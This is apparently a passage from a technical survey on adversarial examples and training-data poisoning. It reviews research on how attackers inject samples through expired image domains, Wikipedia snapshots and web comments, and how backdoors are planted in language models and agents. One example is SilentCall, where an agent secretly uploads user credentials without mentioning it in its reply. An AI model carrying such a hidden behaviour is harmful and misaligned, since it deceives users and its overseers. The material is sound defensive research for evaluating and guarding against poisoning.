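*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks obeying such rules had success rates above 95% on network data, about the same as on images. The researchers had expected the rules to make evasion harder. They then let the attacker change only a random selection of the 41 features. Success began to fall substantially when the attacker controlled about 12 features, and it was still just under 50% with five.

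They attribute this partly to lopsided data. For example, nearly all traffic that used one service was harmless, so switching to that service made an attack look harmless too. They chose 317 samples that the classifier had identified with great confidence, which should have made evasion harder.

The result is less alarming for real networks than it sounds. The rules mostly recorded which features had occurred with each network protocol, and the attack in the main test could even switch protocols. Nobody sent the altered traffic to see whether it still did harm. The test with five features partly addresses this by showing that an attacker may succeed even if most features must stay fixed. But the features a real attacker must preserve are not random and may be the ones the classifier relies on.

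A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), a team with several of the same members, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. They found that up to 82% of the inputs produced by standard attacks broke the rules of network or phishing data, so a defender could reject them outright. Forcing the attacks to obey the rules raised the classifier's accuracy by up to 34%.

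How they learned the rules may explain some of the difference, because their method can keep accidental rules that make evasion look harder than it is. It starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that any training sample breaks. Suppose a data set contains pages with both a login form and a pop-up, and pages with neither, but none with only one. The method would keep the rule that the two always occur together, although an attacker could easily build a page with just a login form.

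The strength of the attack also mattered. Ben-Tov and colleagues learned their rules by the same method as the 2021 study but used a gradient attack designed for tabular data. It succeeded up to 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60% in the 2021 study. Much of the protection in that study therefore seems to have come from using an attack poorly suited to the data.

Rules about what counts as valid data help discard impossible attacks, but they offer little protection against an attacker who takes them into account and still controls a fair number of features. Recent results also support this. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes an attack on network data that ignored the rules and produced values as high as 247,739 in a set of columns that should add up to 1. A version that obeyed the rules took little extra time. In *Constraint-Guided Prediction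 Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), an attack on credit-scoring data followed the rules much more closely than earlier attacks and fooled the model equally well.

How a test handles the rules can therefore change whether a model appears robust. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for financial models, treats altered records that break the rules as invalid and measures how conclusions about robustness vary with the test procedure.

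### The cost of overestimating the attacker

Small limits often miss realistic attacks, but training against an attacker with no limit can backfire. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) show why in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*. They model training as a game in which the defender chooses a filter and the attacker then rewrites messages to evade it. If several rewrites work equally well for the attacker, the defender assumes the one that harms the filter most. The sentence embedding of each rewritten message must keep a minimum cosine similarity to that of the original.

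In one example, a spam message says that an account "has been compromised" and asks the reader to click. Rewording it to say the account "is in danger" gives a similarity of 0.992 to the original and evades the filter. A string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735 but evades the filter by a wider margin. An attacker without limits would choose the random letters, and the filter would then train on spam that nobody would send. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the random letters.

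The researchers trained filters on the earliest 2,000 messages in a large email collection and tested them on mail from later years. They did the same with genuine and fake reviews of mobile phones on Amazon. The later data contained changes real spammers had made, though possibly for reasons unrelated to filters.

The experiments compared minimum similarities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, training each filter from 100 different starting points. The loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance. For vectors of length 1, it allows ten times the distance that 0.999 does. When the attacker could rewrite ten messages instead of one or two, the filter did best in some years and worse in others.

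The main benefit of training against a limited attacker, rather than an unlimited one, was more consistent results. The best filters trained without a limit were nearly as good, but finding them took many more starting points. The main comparison shows the best filter for each test year, which overstates the method's performance because nobody can choose a filter using next year's mail. The results across 100 starting points are more convincing.

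The right limit depends on the attacker. Benfield and colleagues suggest estimating it from pairs of original and altered messages, but they admit that defenders will rarely have the earlier versions of a spam email. Defenders can instead try several limits and compare the resulting filters, but this works only if they have newer attacks to test them on.

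## How many training samples can an attacker inject, and what must they look like?

An attacker who wants to poison a model has to get samples into somebody else's training set, and the injection budget counts only the samples that arrive. To make up a fraction p of a training set that already has n clean samples, the attacker needs to add

m = n × p/(1 − p)

samples. For p = 5%, that means 53 emails in an inbox of 1,000, but about 21 million images in a collection of 408 million. Many samples also get lost on the way:

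samples used in training = samples submitted × share collected × share that survives filtering × share drawn for training

Each of these shares depends on who runs the system and where its data comes from.

### Who can contribute data

An attacker can easily add training samples to a personal spam filter that retrains on received mail, because anyone can email its user. In the word-list attack on SpamBayes, the attacker's messages made up only 1% of the training inbox. The same number of messages would be a negligible share of the training data for a filter that a large provider trains on millions of people's mail.

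Malware detectors learn from files that researchers collect with honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable computers, or through services such as VirusTotal. An outsider can get a file into such a collection but usually can't choose its label, because antivirus programs assign it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, note that people often report labelling errors in these collections. As an exception, they cite PDFRate, the PDF malware detector from earlier sections, whose online version let users confirm or correct its verdicts, so a malicious user could supply wrong labels directly.

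Developers turn a general language model into an assistant with *fine-tuning data*, such as example questions with good answers, and pay people to write or rate some of it. Strangers can't send in examples, but a dishonest contributor could write both the question and the answer. If 200 people contributed equally, each would control 0.5% of the data, minus whatever reviewers rejected. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of data as usually privately curated and safe, but that is a starting assumption of its experiment, not a finding.

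The text for *pretraining*, the much larger first stage of training, comes mostly from the web, where anyone can publish. The hard part for an attacker is getting a crawler to collect their text and a developer's filters to keep it.

### What $60 could buy

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change part of the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this in practice and how much it would cost.

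Image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired since the collectors visited them. Anyone who buys one can serve different images to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, or nearly seven for a cent. They also calculated what $1,000 would buy:

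| Collection | Images | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

An attacker would buy the cheapest domains first, so the price per image rises as they buy more. Expired domains hosted only 0.71% of LAION-400M, so an attacker could not have bought 5% of it this way at any price.

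The attacker can't change the captions and can reach only people who download the collection after the purchase. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues bought several domains from each collection and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. To test whether controlling only the images was enough, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts.

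They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. Six of the collections have since published a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that a download tool can reject any image that has changed. The check stops the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

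Volunteers soon undo most vandalism on Wikipedia, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before the visit can end up in the snapshot even if someone reverts it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. They didn't expect this to happen on that scale, because Wikipedia blocks offenders and limits how fast people can edit. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day before release and applying any corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers reverse half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

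### Following a comment into the training data

Wikipedia is a small part of the text that language models learn from. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection, so 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would be about 0.004% of the collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines public comment sections, a route that reaches many more websites.

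They split the chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the training data into three parts:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

They estimated each part on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in Dolma 3. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, instead of posting on the sites themselves. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3.

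1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The program that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
3. Of the pages with extracted comments, 28.8% passed rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the filters for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. Together, that leaves 5.5%.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the inserted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly improve their chances. Both results make sense if the filters judge the page as a whole, because a short comment then has little influence.

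An attacker who tried pages at random, with a 0.13% chance of success each time, would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. An earlier study found that 250 were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who ignored pages without comments would need only about 6,300 attempts, because each comment on a suitable page has about a 4% chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055). This assumes that the crawler visits the suitable pages again.

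The first step is the weakest part of the estimate. A page that shows comments may not accept one from a stranger, and Graf and colleagues found that at most 23% of such pages had a form that worked without an account. Counting only those would lower the overall figure from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Moderators and comment-spam filters would lower it further, but measuring their effect would have required posting on live sites. Still, even a small part of one crawl contained up to 84,000 pages with open forms, so an attacker would have many pages to try.

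Advertisements were useless for this purpose. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because browsers load most advertisements separately from the page and the crawler doesn't load them.

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents, compared with 7% for an artificial trigger word and 1% for strings of random characters. Paraphrasing is therefore much less effective against attacks that spread an opinion than against attacks that depend on an odd string.

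### What the comments did to trained models

To measure the effect of poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues trained language models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The comments praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, 40 short question-and-answer texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

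The researchers then took 20 new questions about each pair and compared the probabilities the model assigned to an answer favouring the promoted company and to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the promoted company 50% of the time, and the models without poison did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after *instruction tuning* (training on clean example conversations).

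| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

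Before instruction tuning, even the lowest poisoning rate clearly changed the preferences of the larger models, and a hundred times as much poison less than doubled the effect. After tuning, little of the effect remained in the two largest models. Their shifts of 1 to 3 points don't rise steadily with the amount of poison, and with so few test questions they could be due to chance.

These comments also carried "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Comments without labels would be the hardest to spot, and they worked almost as well before instruction tuning, adding 18.2 points in the largest model at the 0.1% rate. But the effect on that model disappeared after tuning, when it was 0.3 points less favourable to the promoted company than the clean model.

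Instruction tuning doesn't remove every kind of poison. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning at most 0.1% of the pretraining data. The backdoor survived tuning on clean data and worked more often in larger models.

Even these small percentages require many comments. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of average length. If each posted comment has a 4% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to reach that rate and 26 million to reach 0.1%. The 250-document attack needs far fewer samples, but it concerns backdoors and doesn't show that so few comments could change a model's opinion of Boeing. The study makes a good case that comments can get into training data, but its evidence that they would change a finished assistant is weak.

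### Poison Fountain and other public campaigns

Some people are openly trying to poison language models. In January 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a project that asks website owners to feed faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. The aim stated on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". At the time, nobody knew whether many sites would join or whether companies could easily filter out the material.

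In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later checked how far the material had spread. They first confirmed that it was faulty by finding at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken program logic, in 68% of a sample of 322 documents.

They then searched the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026, the campaign's first months, and found only 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own address. The one independent site they could check had no record in the archives. Companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so they may have picked up more.

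Next, they ran 2,000 responses from the service through copies of four public filtering systems. The code passed the filter for StarCoder2, a code model, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so somebody would have to upload the faulty code there first. The text did much less consistently:

| Material | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
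|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% kept | 50.8% kept | 0.1% kept |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% kept | 55.3% kept | 0.2% kept |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% kept | 15.3% kept | 0.2% kept |

The filters removed many of the texts for looking like technical documentation, not for being wrong. Format mattered just as much for *tarpits*, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs cut the share of one tarpit's pages that passed the FineWeb filters from 91.9% to 16.4%. The number of samples an attacker can inject can therefore depend heavily on which filters a developer uses.

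Zhang and colleagues found one generated page in FineWeb, a published training set, after searching more than 443 million of its documents. The page came from Nepenthes, a tarpit meant to waste crawlers' time, not from Poison Fountain. They didn't train any models on this material, so their study doesn't show whether it does any damage.

According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group for poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers in its first months. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages found during the search, so this doesn't show that anyone had poisoned a model's training data.

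### Who decides the label

An injected training sample may not help the attacker if it doesn't get the label they want. A spammer, for example, can rarely get recipients to mark advertisements as legitimate. Muñoz-González and colleagues model this constraint by having the attacker start from a set of samples and alter them only in ways that keep the desired label.

Pretraining on text removes this obstacle. A language model learns to predict the next word, so the right answers are part of the text, and whoever writes a comment controls all the answers in it. The image attack gives the attacker partial control, since the captions are fixed but the attacker can buy domains whose captions suit the purpose.

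Malware is a harder case for the attacker. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, simulated an attacker who wants Drebin, the Android detector from earlier sections, to miss one particular malicious app. The attacker can't submit that app labelled as harmless, so they take harmless apps and add about ten of the malicious app's features to each, leaving out the most suspicious ones. If antivirus programs still classify the altered apps as harmless, the detector learns to associate those features with harmless apps.

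To check how such apps would be labeled, the researchers built more than 19,000 of them and scanned them with VirusTotal, which classified 89% as harmless. The rest would have entered the training data as malware and could have worked against the attack. Copying more features from the malicious app would make each sample more effective but also more likely to be labeled malware.

To be valid, each poisoned app must look genuine to whoever labels and checks it. It doesn't have to do anything for the attacker once installed.

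### Samples that don't stand out

A defender may also discard training samples that look unusual or make the model worse. Suciu and colleagues therefore required their samples to resemble existing ones and to leave the classifier's general performance almost intact. They measured the second condition as

performance drop ratio = performance after poisoning ÷ performance before poisoning

A ratio of 0.99 means that the classifier lost 1% of its performance, which its owner would probably not notice.

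The Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defence measures how much each training sample harms the classifier and rejects the worst ones. This works against samples that do obvious damage individually, but it didn't undo any of the attacks on the Android detector because each sample did so little harm. A version that measured only the effect on the targeted app undid 15% of the attacks, but the defender must already know which app the detector misclassified. RONI is also slow, since the number of classifiers to train grows with the number of samples.

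The attacker could inject up to 425 apps, 0.5% of the training set, and the successful attacks used 77 on average. With full knowledge of the detector, half of the attacks worked. To test weaker attackers, Suciu and colleagues described them along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- *Features*: which features the attacker knows about.
- *Algorithm*: how much the attacker knows about the learning method.
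- *Instances*: which training samples the attacker has.
- *Leverage*: which features the attacker can change.

An attacker with partial knowledge tries out the samples on a surrogate and may overestimate how well they will work on the real detector.

| Limit on the attacker | Success on the attacker's surrogate | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Features: knows 20% of them | 79% | 3% |
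| Features: knows 60% of them | 77% | 12% |
| Algorithm: uses a different training method | 42% | 33% |
| Instances: has a tenth of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Leverage: can change only features in the manifest file | 32% | 32% |

The injection budget was the same in every row, but the attack success rate on the real detector ranged from 3% to 50%. A budget is therefore of little use unless the tester also specifies what the attacker knows and can change. For this detector, hiding some features from the attacker reduced success the most. Hiding features did little to protect an image classifier in the study, where attacks still succeeded 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 70% for an attacker with full knowledge.

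### Why researchers assume 5% or less

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, observe that most research on backdoors assumes that the attacker controls a small share of the training data, such as 5% or less. The usual attacker is an outsider who has to hide the poison from the developer, and a large amount would be easier to notice. This is a reasonable argument for a low limit, but not for 5% in particular.

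A 5% limit on injected samples is probably much too high for data from the web. An attacker could never have gained control of that much of LAION-400M by buying domains, and $1,000 would have bought about a hundredth of that amount. For a personal spam filter, the limit may be too low, since 53 emails are easy to send.

The percentage also depends on which set of data the tester measures it against. The image attack by Suciu and colleagues used 16 poisoned images on average, only 0.03% of the 50,000 training images. But the attack worked by updating an already trained network in batches of 32 images, and at least an eighth of the images in each batch they tested were poisoned. Similarly, Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the web text of a language with few speakers, even if that text is a negligible part of the training set.

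Limiting the percentage of injected samples makes no sense if the attacker builds the model. Das and colleagues consider someone who fine-tunes a language model to give biased answers about a politician or company, then offers it on a sharing site such as Hugging Face. This attacker chooses all the training data, including the answers, and has no filter to get past. The only limit is that the model must still work well enough for people to want it.

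According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, in an hour for less than $100. Because such an attack can be this cheap, Das and colleagues also test defences at much higher poisoning rates. A defence that works at 5% may fail when the attacker has poisoned most of the fine-tuning data.

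## How much damage does a given number of injected samples do?

The simplest thing an attacker can poison is an average. Suppose a network monitor flags messages that are much longer than usual, and learns what is usual by averaging the lengths of past messages. Genuine messages have an average length of μ. If an attacker supplies a fraction ε of all the messages and makes each of them z long, the average moves by

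ε(z − μ)

The damage depends on how many samples the attacker injects and on how far from the genuine ones they may lie.

With 990 genuine messages that average 50 kilobytes and 10 injected ones, ε is 1%. To raise the average to 150 kilobytes, each injected message must be 50 + 100/0.01 = 10,050 kilobytes. A single injected message of about 99,000 kilobytes would have the same effect. If the monitor discards everything above 100 kilobytes, ten injected messages can raise the average by at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 kilobytes, and an attacker who supplies half of the data can raise it by at most 25 kilobytes.

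The length limit also determines whether a large training set protects the monitor. Without a limit, an attacker who faces ten times as many genuine messages can still shift the average just as far with ten messages by making each about ten times longer. With the limit, ten messages make up 0.1% of the larger set and raise the average by only 0.05 kilobytes. Limiting the number of injected samples therefore does little to protect an average unless the content of each sample is also limited.

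### When false examples match the true ones

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee a classifier with an error rate of ε once the attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 10%, that fraction is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a spam filter trains on 1,000 genuine emails, of which 100 mention a new product and are all legitimate. The attacker adds 100 emails that mention the product and are labeled "spam". The training set now has 100 product emails with each label, and nothing in it distinguishes the genuine ones from the injected ones. If the filter learns to classify product emails as spam, it misclassifies 10% of genuine mail. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 training emails, or 9.1%.

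The attacker in the theorem chooses the labels as well as the content, which few real attackers can do. The theorem also gives the share of malicious data at which every learner fails, and a particular learner may fail at a much smaller share. When 1% of the training set is malicious, the theorem rules out only error rates of about 1% or less, but a word-list attack of that size made the SpamBayes filter stop recognising about half of the legitimate mail.

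Even two versions of the same system can tolerate very different amounts of injected data. In the network intrusion test by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, performance deteriorated at about 1% injected data under one setting, but not until the share passed 30% under another. Any general rule for estimating damage from the percentage of injected samples must therefore take the learner into account.

The spam example also suggests that an attacker needs few injected samples to attack a narrow target. If only 5 of the 1,000 genuine emails mention the product, 5 false ones are enough to match their number.

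### 250 documents in 72 models

Most studies assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger language models are harder to attack because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average document length in the experiment described next.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations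 three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tried to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They then added the phrase to 300 test passages and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

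With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every size. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published a summary with curves that show roughly how far the perplexity rose by the end of training:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
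| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked at least as well.

### How constant is the number?

Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so the final results show only that the number needed for the attack to succeed is between 100 and 250. The number needed could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing which runs succeeded.

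The training curves show more precisely when the poisoning took effect. The output of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to deteriorate after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, compared with about 150 to 250 for the smallest model. The larger models therefore seem to have needed slightly fewer poisoned documents, even though they trained on far more clean text. The runs with 100 poisoned documents may have only narrowly failed in the larger models.

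Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the extra clean text weakening the poison. The runs with half and twice the usual text changed the amount of clean text while keeping the model size fixed. In both of the smaller model sizes, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data much more. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the trigger worked. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

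They also resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them shared a batch. Training updates the model once per batch, so ten poisoned samples affect only one update if they share a batch, but ten updates if they are in separate batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates to learn the behaviour. If so, the size of each update, which the *learning rate* controls, could also matter. They varied the learning rate in their fine-tuning tests and still concluded that the number of poisoned samples was the main factor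 when these were randomly mixed with clean ones.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour in a model fresh from pretraining.

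### 750 examples were not enough for a hidden command

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more complicated behaviour. They used an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. They fine-tuned it to add a command that uploaded the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026, without mentioning this in its reply. This attacker publishes the model and so can use any number of poisoned samples, but the experiment still shows how much poisoned data is needed to teach the behaviour.

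In 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A run counted as successful if the agent issued the hidden command on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up close to 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples but still depended on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet the share of triggered requests on which the agent issued the command ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

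Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share doesn't. Part of their evidence is that success shows no steady trend when they group the runs by share:

| Poisoned share of the data | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 |

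This evidence is weaker than they suggest. The success rate rises from 0% to 100%, apart from one dip based on 17 runs. But runs with more poisoned examples also tended to have a higher poisoned share, so the table can't separate the two explanations. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. The stronger evidence is that a poisoned share of nearly one half did not help when there were too few poisoned examples.

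The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors produced the command on at most 2% of ordinary requests, which lacked the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With just 795 clean examples, the typical successful backdoor produced the command on 94% of ordinary requests, because the agents had learned the command but not when to use it. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore needs enough poisoned examples to teach the behaviour and enough clean ones to confine it to the trigger.

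### Ten examples can be enough for something simpler

The threshold of 750 does not apply to other attacks. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and only 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained the models to mention a particular year, animal, place or name whenever they performed one task, such as writing a poem from a title, so the task itself was the trigger.

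Each of 11 models mentioned the planted item in more than 70% of responses in the most vulnerable of its 16 configurations. The overall average of 38.8% is a fairer guide to a typical attack. Training also made six passes over the data, compared with two in the hidden-command experiment, so it used each poisoned example more often.

Including the planted item five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. The success rate fell from 34% to 12% as the responses grew from 100 to 1,000 words. Model size had no consistent effect.

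Three of the same researchers used more poison in a later study, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026). They trained 108 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, and 53 attacks succeeded. Only 3 of the 36 attacks on long stories succeeded. Shortening the poisoned stories without removing any planted content made the attacks stronger.

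Their detector searches for recurring phrases. Its results closely follow the strength of the attack, so they indirectly show how the effect grows with the number of injected examples. The detector recognised 15 of 36 poisoned models with 10 examples, 24 with 30 and 25 with 50, so going from 10 to 30 examples made much more difference than going from 30 to 50.

### 2,500 documents with almost no effect

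The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining had to survive several rounds of clean training and then make an agent run a harmful command. They used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained them all on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. A request counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance per attempt was lower than these rates:

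| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that can occur naturally in a user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

With the same amount of poison, the largest model's success rate was almost nine times higher with one trigger than with the other. Writing the documents in a different style made an even bigger difference, reducing that model's rate with the natural trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%.

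Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string. In a single run at each level, the success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably due to chance. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues.

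These runs can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because all the models trained on the same amount of text. They do show that a number measured for one behaviour can be a poor guide to another, especially if the model goes through more training before anyone uses it:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
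| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command in a certain year | Fewer than 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| Sun and colleagues | Planted name, place, animal or year in one task | 10 | 38.8% success on average |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% success after all training |

### Overall quality depends on the fraction

A backdoor is supposed to leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact. An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse needs much more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage as

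Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1

and tested both models on clean text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which a share ε of the tokens was poisoned. The poisoned passages contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, much like those of Souly and colleagues, but the test text contained no trigger. The damage approximately followed a power law:

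Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Damage grows with the amount of poison raised to the power a, so ten times as much poison does ten times as much damage if a is 1, about 32 times as much if a is 1.5, and a hundred times as much if a is 2. In the experiments, a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Each poisoned model trained on the same total number of tokens as its clean counterpart, so it also had less clean text, which may account for some of the damage.

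Smooth mathematical models predict an exponent of 2, meaning that damage grows as ε². For example, if the network monitor uses the average to predict the length of the next message, poisoning raises its mean squared error on genuine messages by the square of the shift, ε²(z − μ)². Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this result. At the best possible setting of a model's parameters, a small move in any direction raises the error only in proportion to the square of the move, so a move proportional to ε does damage proportional to ε². The proof requires that the training loss vary smoothly with ε and that the error rise in every direction from the best setting.

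### How a cutoff changes the exponent

To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues combine data that contain rare extreme values with a cutoff that limits them. Suppose the share of genuine messages longer than t falls as t^(−q), where a smaller q means more very long messages. The monitor now shortens any recorded length above τ to τ. Ignoring constant factors, two errors result:

- The cutoff discards part of the genuine long messages, which lowers the average by τ^(−(q−1)).
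- The poison can still raise the average by ετ.

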